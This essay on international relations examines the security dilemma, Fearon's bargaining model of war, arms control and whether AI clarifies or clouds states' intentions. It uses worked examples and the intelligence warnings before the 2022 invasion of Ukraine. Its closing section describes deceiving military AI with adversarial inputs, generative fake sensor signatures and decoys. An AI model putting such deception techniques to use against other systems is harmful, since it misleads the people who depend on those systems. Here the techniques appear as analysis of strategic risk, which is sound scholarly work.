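# Artificial intelligence, the security dilemma and arms control: what happens when civilian progress makes military capability easier to acquire

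## The security dilemma, the fog of war and arms control

The security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure and lead them to respond. No higher authority protects states, so each provides its own defence, and the forces it builds can usually attack its neighbours too. Two states may therefore end up in an arms race, or even a war, that neither wanted. Arms control is the attempt to limit this danger by agreement. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects both the dilemma and arms control because armed forces use it to collect and interpret information and are building it into weapons, and because much of it comes from civilian companies.

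The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), but the problem is much older. In the fifth century BCE, Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. Herz began from anarchy, which here means the lack of a common government, not chaos. Groups that live side by side without such a government worry about being attacked or dominated, so they gather power. Their power frightens the others, who prepare for the worst, and the cycle continues because nobody ever feels entirely safe. Herz regarded the nuclear standoff of 1950 as an extreme case of a problem people had faced throughout history.

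The British historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at much the same idea at the same time, but emphasised psychology. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* he traced war to fear and misunderstanding between states inclined towards peace, rather than to special wickedness on one side. As Booth and Wheeler explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), his "irreducible dilemma" is that leaders cannot feel the fear that other leaders have of them. They know that their own intentions are peaceful and cannot see how anyone could doubt it. Butterfield thought statesmen would never overcome this, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), a study of Herz's thought.

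Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, was less pessimistic and asked when the problem is severe and when it is mild. He defines the dilemma as the fact that many of the means by which a state tries to become more secure make other states less secure. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but governments seldom have such an option. Before 1914, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. British ministers saw the growing German fleet as a threat of conquest. They thought their own fleet posed no comparable danger to Germany, since no naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. They often overlooked the German colonies and merchant ships that the Royal Navy could seize in any dispute.

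### Why two states that prefer restraint may still arm

Jervis explained the mechanism with the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts will trap a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Translated into arms policy, the stag is mutual disarmament and the rabbit is a stock of weapons. Each of two states, A and B, ranks the four possible outcomes from first (best) to fourth (worst):

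| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 1st, B: 1st | A: 4th, B: 2nd |
| **A arms** | A: 2nd, B: 4th | A: 3rd, B: 3rd |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so neither has a reason to arm if the other holds back. But if either state is going to arm, the other does better to arm too, so mutual arming (the bottom right-hand cell) sustains itself once it has begun. Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

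The trust that restraint requires depends on how bad the worst outcome is. A ranking doesn't measure how much A prefers one outcome to another, so suppose for illustration that the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to A, and let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If the worst outcome is instead a catastrophe, such as conquest, worth −20, restraint is better only when *p* is above 22/23, or about 96%. A would then arm if it saw a 5% chance that B would arm, even though A still prefers mutual disarmament to every other outcome.

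This is why Jervis held that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. States that can survive being cheated can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, was fairly relaxed about upheavals on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs.

In a stag hunt, every state prefers mutual restraint, but each may still doubt that the others will cooperate. The other side may misunderstand the situation, lack self-control or distrust a third party. Voicing these doubts makes them worse, because a state that learns it is suspected has more reason to expect its partner to arm. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, and officials sometimes fail to consider restraint at all. Jervis reproduced a 1903 British army memorandum about rival railways near the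 border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building because Britain would gain if it built alone, would be much worse off if Russia built alone, and would be poorer but otherwise no better off than before if both built. He did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

The stag hunt is the more hopeful model for any plan that relies on better information, because proof that the rival will hold back removes the reason to arm. In the prisoner's dilemma, which writers on arms races use at least as often, each side most wants to arm while the other does not, so if the game is played only once, the same proof encourages a state to exploit its rival's restraint. Jervis thought that repetition makes the two games more alike, since a state that expects to deal with its rival indefinitely has more to lose by cheating, and that breaking a large bargain into small steps helps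 for the same reason.

Leaders who do not know about the security dilemma make it worse. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured the US Senate that the North Atlantic treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. On that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of Soviet guilt. The opposite mistake, treating a greedy state as an insecure one, can do more harm. Britain in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances, partly because of what its leaders believed about the origins of the First World War. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) distinguishes between these two kinds of rival. The standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it. Measures that deter an insecure state can also frighten it, so policymakers have to take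 the security dilemma into account. The theory does not give governments a way to determine which kind of rival they face.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy or cheap it is to attack compared with defending. In peacetime, arms races depend on whether a dollar of defence offsets a dollar of attack. In a crisis, whether a scare turns into a war depends on whether it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. The second is offence-defence distinguishability, which is how easily observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Together, the two variables give four cases.

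| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | Dilemma present but manageable: the fortress age in Europe, about 1660 to 1740 |
| **Postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible: France and Germany in 1940, roughly | Doubly stable: the Pacific under the naval agreements of 1922 |

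Before 1914 Bismarck's short, decisive wars had persuaded most European leaders that attack would win. Each side believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each knew that the other believed it. Even states content with what they had were under pressure to behave like aggressors. (Jervis admitted that the fit is imperfect, because the same powers had got through a series of earlier crises without war.)

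Where defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces look alike, a state's build-up adds more to its own safety than it takes from its neighbour's, and the neighbour can restore the balance with a smaller build-up. Jervis thought most of history came closest to this case. He named no single period, but the fortress age is a reasonable example, because strong walls again gave much of the protection that artillery had taken away, while the armies and mobile guns that supplemented them could still support an attack.

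Jervis offered only a hypothetical example of a world in which attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive postures can be told apart. In it, both superpowers relied on missile submarines, which had become easy to hunt. The western front in 1940 is a rough historical example. France relied on fixed fortifications, Germany had built mobile armour to get past them, and any observer could see the difference. Germany won quickly, but the example is imperfect because hardly anyone outside Berlin had expected an attack to succeed.

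The naval agreements made at Washington in 1922 are the closest governments have come to deliberately building a doubly stable world. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's navy was then too small to defeat the American fleet except close to home, and the American fleet would have had to cross an ocean without protected bases to attack Japan. This arrangement held for a time but had collapsed by 1941, when Japan sought to take Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. Jervis's own example is the Europe of the 1900s, which he argued would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood what trenches and machine guns would do. That decade belongs in the best cell by its technology but in the worst by its leaders' beliefs, which suggests that mistaken ideas about new weapons can do as much harm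 as the weapons.

The standing objection to separating offensive from defensive weapons is that most weapons can be used for both attack and defence. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate to the disarmament talks between the wars, remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. In Booth and Wheeler's example of a sword and a shield, the shield looks defensive until its owner advances behind it. Russian and Chinese planners have seen American missile defences in the same way, as cover for a disarming first strike. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which appear purely defensive.

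Jervis accepted most of this but replied that the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons still exists, even if it is blurred. Few weapons are useful only for attack, but fortifications, fixed guns, warning systems and a railway gauge that does not match the neighbour's are almost useless for it. Other weapons can be judged by how much each side would need them if the other had none. France could have used tanks well in 1940 to cut off the German advance, but would not have needed them if Germany had had none, whereas Germany would have needed tanks to break the French lines even if France had had none. By that test the tank favours the attacker, and most delegations between the wars agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were of special value to a state planning an attack. Jervis conceded that the comparison gives no clear answer for most naval and tactical air forces.

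Rosato (2026) poses a more radical challenge in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing from the record of 1871 to 1990 that great powers are always under the security dilemma and almost invariably compete because of it, whatever the offence-defence balance. If that is right, no technology can free them from the dilemma. A new technology could still make them compete more or less intensely, since Rosato allows that the intensity varies.

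### Three kinds of uncertainty

The phrase "fog of war" covers at least three kinds of ignorance. A government or its military may not know where enemy forces are, what those forces can do (for example, how far a missile flies or whether new software works under fire), or what the rival government wants and how much it would sacrifice to get it. A satellite photograph can show that an armoured brigade is near a border. Test data and years of watching exercises help analysts judge what the brigade can do, but analysts cannot determine from any of this evidence whether it is there to invade or to deter an invasion.

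The image of fog goes back to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that three quarters of the things on which action in war is based lie in a "fog of greater or lesser uncertainty". He defined information in *On War* as all the knowledge one has of the enemy and his country, which includes the enemy's strength as well as his position, and warned that much of it is contradictory. But his examples come from the battlefield, where actual fog hides the enemy until too late, keeps a battery from firing, or stops a report from reaching the general. He was writing about the conduct of wars already under way, in which each side knows that the other is hostile.

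The security dilemma exists only when a government is unsure what a rival intends. Jervis pointed out that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed, because neither suspected the other. Once a government has concluded that a rival is a definite threat, Booth and Wheeler call the situation a strategic challenge rather than a security dilemma. They divide the security dilemma into a dilemma of interpretation (are the rival's forces for defence or for attack?) and a dilemma of response (should one deter or reassure?). Doubt about what weapons can do makes both harder and can frighten a government that was calm before, but it would not start an arms spiral without some doubt about what the rival wants.

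Doubt about what a rival wants is also the hardest to remove. A government's aims are private information, which its rivals cannot observe directly, and this is why they also matter in the bargaining theory of war. Scholars disagree about how far states can overcome this problem. According to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, offensive realists hold that states cannot know one another's motives and intentions, while defensive realists answer that a state can reveal its preferences by changing its military posture. Even if defensive realists are right, a state's aims can change. Jervis wrote in 1978 that perfect inspection would show what a rival has today but could not guarantee that it will not turn aggressive later.

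### Arms control, disarmament, verification and dual use

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two of the founders of arms control theory, defined arms control broadly in 1961. They included every kind of military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. A telephone line between two capitals would count. The term is usually used more narrowly, to mean agreed limits on the possession, development or use of weapons.

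Disarmament reduces or eliminates a class of weapons, whereas other limits leave it in place. The distinction is not always clear. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, which advocates of disarmament praise for abolishing a whole category of weapon, covered only land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and bound only two countries. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) separates three aims that negotiators pursue under the name of arms control: disarmament, stability (limiting the weapons that reward striking first) and advantage (limiting the other side more than oneself). One treaty can serve several of these aims. The Washington agreements made the Pacific easier to defend and also limited Japan to six ships for every ten American ones. A treaty is therefore weak evidence that its parties trust each other.

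Verification means judging from collected evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement. Collecting the evidence is a separate task, and governments that share the same photographs can still disagree about what they show. How much verification a state needs depends on how much undetected cheating would harm it. As in the stag hunt, a state that could lose everything if another cheats will ask for near-certainty. Such caution is reasonable, since Germany and Japan both cheated on their naval commitments between the world wars.

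A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. This is different from being useful for both attack and defence. An anti-aircraft missile can support either but has no civilian use, whereas a railway carries grain and passengers in peacetime and troops in war. Jervis noted that new transport links alarm neighbouring states more when they have no commercial value, because only a military motive can explain them, so a link with obvious commercial value reveals much less about a state's intentions. A technology's dual-use distinguishability is how easily observers can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) classified AI as dual-use and wrote that commercial firms and a global supply chain drive its development, whereas armed forces developed most earlier military technologies themselves.

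Three claims about AI and international security use these terms. The first is that AI reduces the fog of war by letting states see their rivals' interests. The second is that AI makes the security dilemma worse. Meserole made this claim as early as 2018, arguing that nobody knew how armies would use AI or how powerful it would become. The third is that fast civilian progress complicates arms control and disarmament by lowering the barriers to military capability.

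## Whether AI can reveal what an adversary wants

The claim that AI reduces the fog of war is the most hopeful of the three. If governments arm and fight partly because they misread one another, machines that help them read the evidence should make everyone safer. Davis (2019) made an early, cautious version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*. Intelligence agencies were collecting more images, intercepts and reports than their analysts could absorb, and machine learning is suited to this kind of problem. Davis expected this to improve strategic stability to the extent that better information leads to informed decisions.

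Spelled out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Wars arise partly from private information.
2. AI turns more data into better estimates of what a rival is hiding.
3. Those estimates cover the rival's interests and resolve as well as its capabilities.
4. Leaders believe the estimates and act on them.
5. Leaders who know what the other side would accept strike bargains instead of fighting.

The first step rests on a well-developed theory and the second is plausible for many kinds of data, but most of the difficulty comes after these two.

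### Why states that could bargain still fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that war is wasteful, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement it produces. He argued that neither the lack of a higher authority to prevent war nor the winner's expectation of profit explains why states fight, because a deal on the same terms would have spared both sides the losses. Fearon made the same objection to the security dilemma, which explains why states arm but not why two frightened and well-armed states cannot find terms that both prefer to war.

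His model shows that such terms normally exist. Suppose that A and B dispute a prize, and let *x* be A's share of it, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (all of it). If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, in the same units as the prize. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers peace if *x* is above *p* − *a*, and B prefers peace if *x* is below *p* + *b*. Since both costs are positive, there is always a range of shares that both sides prefer to war, which Fearon called the bargaining range. The costs are relative to what each side stands to gain, so they are lower for a state that cares more about the prize. Interests and resolve therefore affect *a* and *b*, while capabilities determine *p*.

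The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided. Some prizes are hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which the candidates could not easily share. But states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another, so Fearon did not think that indivisible prizes explain many wars.

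States can miss the bargaining range because they disagree about who would win. In Fearon's illustration, two people can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. At even odds, the fight is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. Even when states agree about the odds, they can miss the range because one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer.

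The two sides don't simply tell each other how strong and determined they are, because each also wants a good deal, and a state that exaggerates either may get a better one. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the warning had little effect in Berlin. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have given such a warning even if it had intended to back down. Meanwhile the German chancellor was hiding how firmly he supported Austria, so he avoided asking the British directly what they would do.

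Actions are more convincing than words if a less determined state would hesitate to take them. Governments therefore signal their determination by mobilising troops, signing alliances or making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. Fearon concluded that such signals can themselves raise the risk of war.

Intelligence is attractive because a government that can find out for itself does not have to take its rival's word. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 looks like a case where it might have worked. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing its war plan would have ruined the plan. If Russian analysts had worked out the quality of that army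 on their own, the Tsar might have conceded more over Korea and Manchuria.

But the same case shows that intelligence can do harm by widening a disagreement when only one side has better information. Japan had a far better intelligence service than Russia, and the two sides disagreed partly about Russia's weaknesses, which Japan saw accurately. AI could widen a disagreement in the same way if it improves the estimates of the better-informed state and leaves the other state's mistakes uncorrected.

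Analysts with identical facts may also reach different conclusions because war is complicated, a source of disagreement that Fearon set aside because it isn't strictly rational. AI could plausibly reduce such disagreement, although two governments might still disagree if their systems had learned from different data. States may also resist being understood. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* analyses models in which neither side starts with private information. Each still has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its military capacity, even though this creates a risk of war.

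### A worked example of an imperfect estimate

In a hypothetical dispute, A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6 and suffers damage of 10 whether or not it wins, so war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A. B wins with probability 0.4. It suffers damage of 5 if it is resolute and 25 if it is weak, so war is worth 40 − 5 = 35 to a resolute B and 40 − 25 = 15 to a weak one. B knows which type it is, but A does not.

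A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights. (B accepts an offer that is exactly as good as fighting.) A has only two offers worth considering:

| | B is weak | B is resolute |
|---|---|---|
| **A offers 35** | B accepts, A keeps 65 | B accepts, A keeps 65 |
| **A offers 15** | B accepts, A keeps 85 | B fights, war is worth 50 to A |

Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B is weak. Offering 35 gives A 65 for certain. Offering 15 gives A an average of 85*q* + 50(1 − *q*), which is 50 + 35*q*. Offering 15 is therefore better on average when 50 + 35*q* is more than 65, or when *q* is above 3/7 (about 43%). B cannot convince A that it is resolute just by announcing it, because a weak B would gain 20 if A believed the announcement and so would announce the same thing.

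Suppose first that *q* is 0.6 and that this matches the true odds. A gambles because it expects 71 on average instead of 65. War follows whenever B is resolute, which is 40% of the time.

Suppose A now has an AI system that identifies B's type correctly 90% of the time. In 100 such disputes, B is weak in 60, and the system labels 54 of them "weak" and 6 "resolute". B is resolute in the other 40, and the system labels 36 of them "resolute" and 4 "weak". When A sees the label "weak", B is weak in 54 of 58 cases, or 93%, so A offers 15. When A sees "resolute", B is weak in only 6 of 42 cases, or 14%, so A offers 35. War now breaks out only in the 4 disputes in which the system labels a resolute B "weak", so the risk falls from 40% to 4%, as the optimists would hope.

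Suppose instead that *q* is 0.3. Without a system, A makes the safe offer and there is no war. Now suppose A has a system that is right 70% of the time. Out of 100 disputes, B is weak in 30, and the system labels 21 of those "weak". B is resolute in the other 70, and the system wrongly labels 21 of those "weak". When A sees a "weak" label, the probability that B is weak is therefore 21/42, or 50%. That is above 43%, so A gambles, and war follows in the 21 disputes where B is resolute. The system's information has raised the risk of war from zero to 21%.

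A has good reason to use the system. Its average result rises from 65 to about 66, because the extra it wins from weak opponents slightly outweighs what it loses in wars. On average, B loses about four times as much as A gains.

The table shows the risk of war for several levels of accuracy.

| A's belief that B is weak | No system | 70% accurate | 90% accurate | 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
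| **0.6** | 40% | 12% | 4% | 0.4% |
| **0.3** | 0% | 21% | 7% | 0.7% |

In the bottom row, a system less than about 64% accurate would do no harm, because A would ignore it. Once A relies on the system, more accuracy reduces the risk, but only a perfect system would bring it back to where it was with no system. Game theorists have found a similar pattern in more general versions of the model, where a state with several informative but noisy signals can be more likely to end up at war than a state with none.

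The effect of an imperfect AI estimate therefore depends on how the government would have behaved without it. A government already inclined to take risks becomes more selective about them. A cautious government may push harder because of the estimate, and it will sometimes push the wrong opponent. Nobody can predict which will happen from the estimate's accuracy alone.

The risk of war also depends on whether leaders know how accurate the system is. Suppose that *q* is 0.2 and the system is 70% accurate. A "weak" label then raises the probability that B is weak to only 37%, and if A knows the system's accuracy, it still makes the safe offer. If A wrongly believes that the system is 90% accurate, it puts the probability at 69% and gambles, and war occurs in 24% of all cases. The example leaves out any attempt by B to fool the system, which would make matters worse for A.

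### Commitment problems

In Fearon's other main explanation of war, two states may know everything about each other and agree about which bargains are better than war, yet still fight because one cannot trust the other to keep a bargain later.

A large first-strike advantage creates this problem. Let *p*₁ be A's chance of winning if A attacks first and *p*₂ its chance if B does. If *p*₁ − *p*₂ is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division holds, because at least one side will always gain by attacking. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often this large. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that July. He thought it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range, so that private information and other problems can more easily lead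 to war. He also criticized Jervis's use of the stag hunt, arguing that two states that want only to coordinate on restraint should be able to do so by talking.

He considered preventive war more common. Suppose that the prize yields 1 unit a year, that each side values next year's unit at 90% of this year's, and that B would lose 2 units by fighting, whether or not it won. These numbers are invented too, but the model is Fearon's. A would win a war this year with probability 0.3, but from next year onwards its chance will be 0.7. If B fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 10 units in total, so fighting is worth 7 − 2 = 5. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole of this year's unit. From next year A will be strong enough to take 0.9 a year, leaving B with 0.1 a year, which is worth 0.9 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, so B attacks. Both sides would be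 better off if A could commit to moderate demands in the future, but nobody can enforce such a promise.

Better intelligence does not help B in this model. B attacks because it correctly expects A to grow stronger, and a reliable forecast of A's rise would only make the case for war clearer. Agreement about relative power is part of the cause of the war. A rising state can sometimes avoid war by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, which is one argument for arms control.

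*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends Fearon's theory to AI itself. It argues that private information and, especially, commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state comes close to building a superintelligence. A rival might expect to be permanently weaker afterwards and be unable to rely on any promise from the leading state. The situation has no precedent, so no historical record directly supports the argument, but it shows how AI could give states more to fear while also helping them learn more about each other.

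### Visible preparations and disputed intentions in Ukraine

Much of the use of AI in military intelligence has been to find things. Davis described how the US agency responsible for satellite imagery was using AI to pick out missiles and troops, and how Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, began by helping to locate Islamic State fighters in drone and satellite data. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory trained neural networks to search text, images and video for signs of nuclear proliferation. Davis called AI a great advance in finding needles in haystacks "as long as you know what you are looking for". Analysts know what a missile launcher looks like, but images of a government's forces may look the same whether or not it is bluffing.

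The months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 show how much good evidence can reveal about an adversary's intentions. Few governments have had so much warning of a war, although the case does not directly test AI. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, traces how American officials came to expect the invasion and how others responded. In September 2021 analysts noticed that Russia's annual exercise with Belarus was unusually large. By mid-October President Biden's advisers could show him the size and position of the Russian forces, their stockpiles of food and munitions, and their plans to attack on several fronts, including an assault on Kyiv. Some of this information came from satellite images, and the rest came from intercepted communications and human sources. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said that the briefings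 conveyed what the Russian leaders were actually thinking.

Most of the allies were unconvinced. At a summit in Rome at the end of October, only the British prime minister took the idea of an invasion seriously; the French, German and Italian leaders found it implausible. When Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors in mid-November, Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states accepted her assessment. Some of the others thought the troops were there for an exercise, as Russia claimed, or to frighten Ukraine into concessions, or for a limited attack. A few had a worry typical of the security dilemma, that a strong response by NATO would provoke the invasion it was meant to prevent.

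All of these explanations were consistent with the presence of the troops. The Ukrainian defence ministry acknowledged the build-up but regarded it as more of the political pressure that Russia had applied before. French and German officials questioned what Russia would gain from invading and pointed out that it would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces in place. Their reading of Russia's capabilities was sensible, but it misled them about Russia's intentions because they assumed that Vladimir Putin had made the same calculation and reached the same conclusion.

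In Fearon's terms, the build-up was a costly signal, but it did not distinguish a state that wants to extract concessions from one that wants to invade, since both would send tanks to the border. In December American officials gave the *Washington Post* a declassified document, with satellite photographs, that predicted an offensive by as many as 175,000 troops. In late January they revealed that Russia was building field hospitals, which a bluffing government has less reason to provide. The hospitals were only suggestive evidence, since a government that knows it is being watched might build them to make its bluff more convincing. Commercial satellite companies and social media let journalists and private citizens see much of the build-up for themselves. This made the American account of the build-up more credible, but photographs could not establish the purpose of the preparations.

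The Americans and the British correctly judged Russia's intentions months in advance, so an adversary's intentions can sometimes be known. They seem to have succeeded because they had access to Russian plans and conversations. AI may help analysts get through intercepted material faster, but someone has to intercept it first, and more photographs are not a substitute for it.

Access of this kind also makes an estimate harder to share. The allies asked for more proof, but Washington held back much of its raw intelligence to protect its sources. Its mistaken assessment of Iraq before the 2003 war had also hurt its credibility. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine found the early warnings too vague, and reasoned that if the danger was so urgent, the Americans should have sent advanced weapons much sooner. He also feared that talk of war would damage the economy and that a full mobilisation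 would give Putin a pretext. The head of Ukrainian military intelligence, by contrast, said in November that his own estimate of the timing almost matched the American one. Anyone who could not inspect the secret material used to train an AI system would have similar doubts about its estimates.

After a month of briefings, the allies still disagreed about the intelligence but agreed to plan for an invasion. That agreement may have been the most useful result of the warnings before the war, and it did not require a consensus about what Putin wanted.

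The warnings did not produce a bargain. William Burns, the director of the CIA, went to Moscow in early November to tell Putin what Washington had seen and what consequences he would face if he invaded. Biden repeated the warning by video link in December. An article from the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2023) concluded that the American disclosures did not change Putin's plans, although they may have stopped Russia from staging provocations to justify the attack. Burns came away believing that Putin had already decided to invade because his opportunity to control Ukraine was closing. If Burns was right, the invasion looks more like a preventive war than a misunderstanding, and better knowledge of Putin's intentions could not have averted it by itself.

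Better estimates of the likely course of the war in Ukraine might have mattered a great deal. Biden's advisers expected Ukraine to resist, but they thought Russian forces could take Kyiv within days, and the Russian plan evidently relied on a similar assumption. Both were wrong, and Russia might not have attacked had it known how well Ukraine would fight. The Americans made this mistake even though they had shared intelligence with Ukraine for years.

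### Prediction and judgment

A government with a good estimate of what a rival wants must still decide what to do about it. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, distinguish prediction, which means filling in missing information from the information available, from judgment, which means deciding what matters and how much. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and this makes judgment more valuable because decisions require both. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armed forces that use more AI to need more human judgment.

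They sort military tasks by how much data there is and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

Intelligence as a whole belongs in the bottom left-hand cell, because modern sensors produce enormous quantities of data. Predicting whether a particular leader will start a particular war fits better in the cell to its right. Analysts can train a system on millions of images of military vehicles, but on only a handful of decisions to invade a neighbour, each made by a different person in different circumstances. A later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), adds that prediction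 needs both good data and clear judgment, and that either may be lacking in war.

In the worked example, the probability that B is weak is a prediction, which an AI system can improve. The 3/7 threshold comes from A's payoffs, including the cost of 10 that A attaches to war, and no forecast of B's behaviour can determine what that cost should be. If A's leaders put it at 30 instead, war is worth only 30 to them, and the gamble is better than the safe offer only when *q* is above 7/11, or about 64%. With an estimate of 0.6, A would therefore gamble if its leaders put the cost at 10 but make the safe offer if they put it at 30.

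Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing in 2020, when most successful AI systems classified things or forecast numbers. An analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the line between machines that predict and people who judge will become increasingly blurred. That seems right about how staffs will work, because a system that summarises the intelligence, lists the options and recommends one of them already relies on assumptions about what matters. The distinction is still useful because it helps leaders identify which assumptions to look for. However capable the system is, someone still has to choose whose values it should apply.

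### Forecasting attacks and leaders' decisions

Governments are already moving in this direction. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) note that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about whether to go to war, through the collection and analysis of intelligence, and they expect it to contribute more directly. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed with defence companies to supply AI for national security work. Palantir, Anthropic's partner, promised that the result would "dramatically improve intelligence analyses", and Scale AI advertised a version of Meta's model for tasks such as understanding adversaries' vulnerabilities. These sales claims don't show how well any system can judge a foreign leader's intentions.

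Erskine and Miller also mention reports that the security consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have tried using AI to anticipate attacks, but they give no success rates. The contractors built a tool to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, which was an easier problem than the one NATO faced in 2021. The Taliban attacked often, which gave the system many examples to learn from, and nobody doubted that they were hostile. Predicting where and when a known enemy will strike next reduces the fog of war in Clausewitz's sense, but it does little to show whether a government that has not attacked is planning to.

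Accuracy figures are also hard to interpret when the event being predicted is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 out of every 1,000 military build-ups near a border end in an invasion, and that a system correctly classifies 90% of the build-ups that lead to an invasion and 90% of those that don't. It raises the alarm for 18 of the 20 invasions and for 98 of the 980 harmless build-ups, so only 18 of its 116 alarms, about one in six, are correct. A system that never raised the alarm would be right 98% of the time but useless, because it would miss every invasion. To decide whether to trust a forecast, a government therefore needs to know how often the system's alarms were correct and how many invasions it missed, on cases that were not in its training data.

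Leaders could also trust a forecast too readily, the opposite of the sceptics' error in 2021. Erskine and Miller warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer recommends, and fear that politicians will treat a system's output as the product of careful deliberation. Even a forecast that is right nine times in ten can lead a cautious government to make a demand that starts a war.

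A forecaster may be trying to predict a decision that an adversary has not yet made. A leader can keep troops at a border for weeks while deciding whether to use them, and the decision may depend on how the other side responds in the meantime. An analyst who read every document in the leader's office at that stage would find plans and perhaps a preference, but no decision. Any AI system could at most estimate the probability of an attack, and a government that acts on the estimate may change that probability.

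## How AI can add to uncertainty between adversaries

Rivals who know that a government relies on AI to analyse them will change what they reveal. They will also use AI themselves, which can make their behaviour harder to interpret. Deception, unclear signals, misplaced trust in machines and the speed of decisions may leave both sides less certain of each other.

### Deception

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that AI may favour the side that is hiding over the side that is searching, although military planners have often assumed that better sensors and computers do the opposite. Hiders know the truth about their own forces and can record them as much as they like, whereas searchers have to train their systems on data that is noisy, incomplete and possibly false. A hider can use its records to train a generative adversarial network, a pair of programs in which one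 produces fakes, the other tries to spot them, and each improves in response to the other. The network could then produce fake sensor signatures of important military targets. Programs that detect fakes need genuine examples for comparison, and the hider could spoil those by adding artificial traces to its real radio traffic.

Military systems also have to merge reports from many sensors into tracks of many targets. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so the systems approximate, and an adversary who understands the approximations may be able to exploit them. Geist and Blumenthal imagine "fog of war machines", automated planners that arrange decoys, false signals and real equipment so that neither people nor computers can make sense of the scene.

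The best evidence comes from experiments on image recognition. *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes 2020) describes a team that used a few strips of tape to make a driverless car read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, and engineers who painted a small turtle so that an algorithm consistently identified it as a rifle. Such tricks exploit patterns that a machine relies on but that may mean nothing to a person. However, these demonstrations used image classifiers of the 2010s, and neither article describes an intelligence agency being deceived this way.

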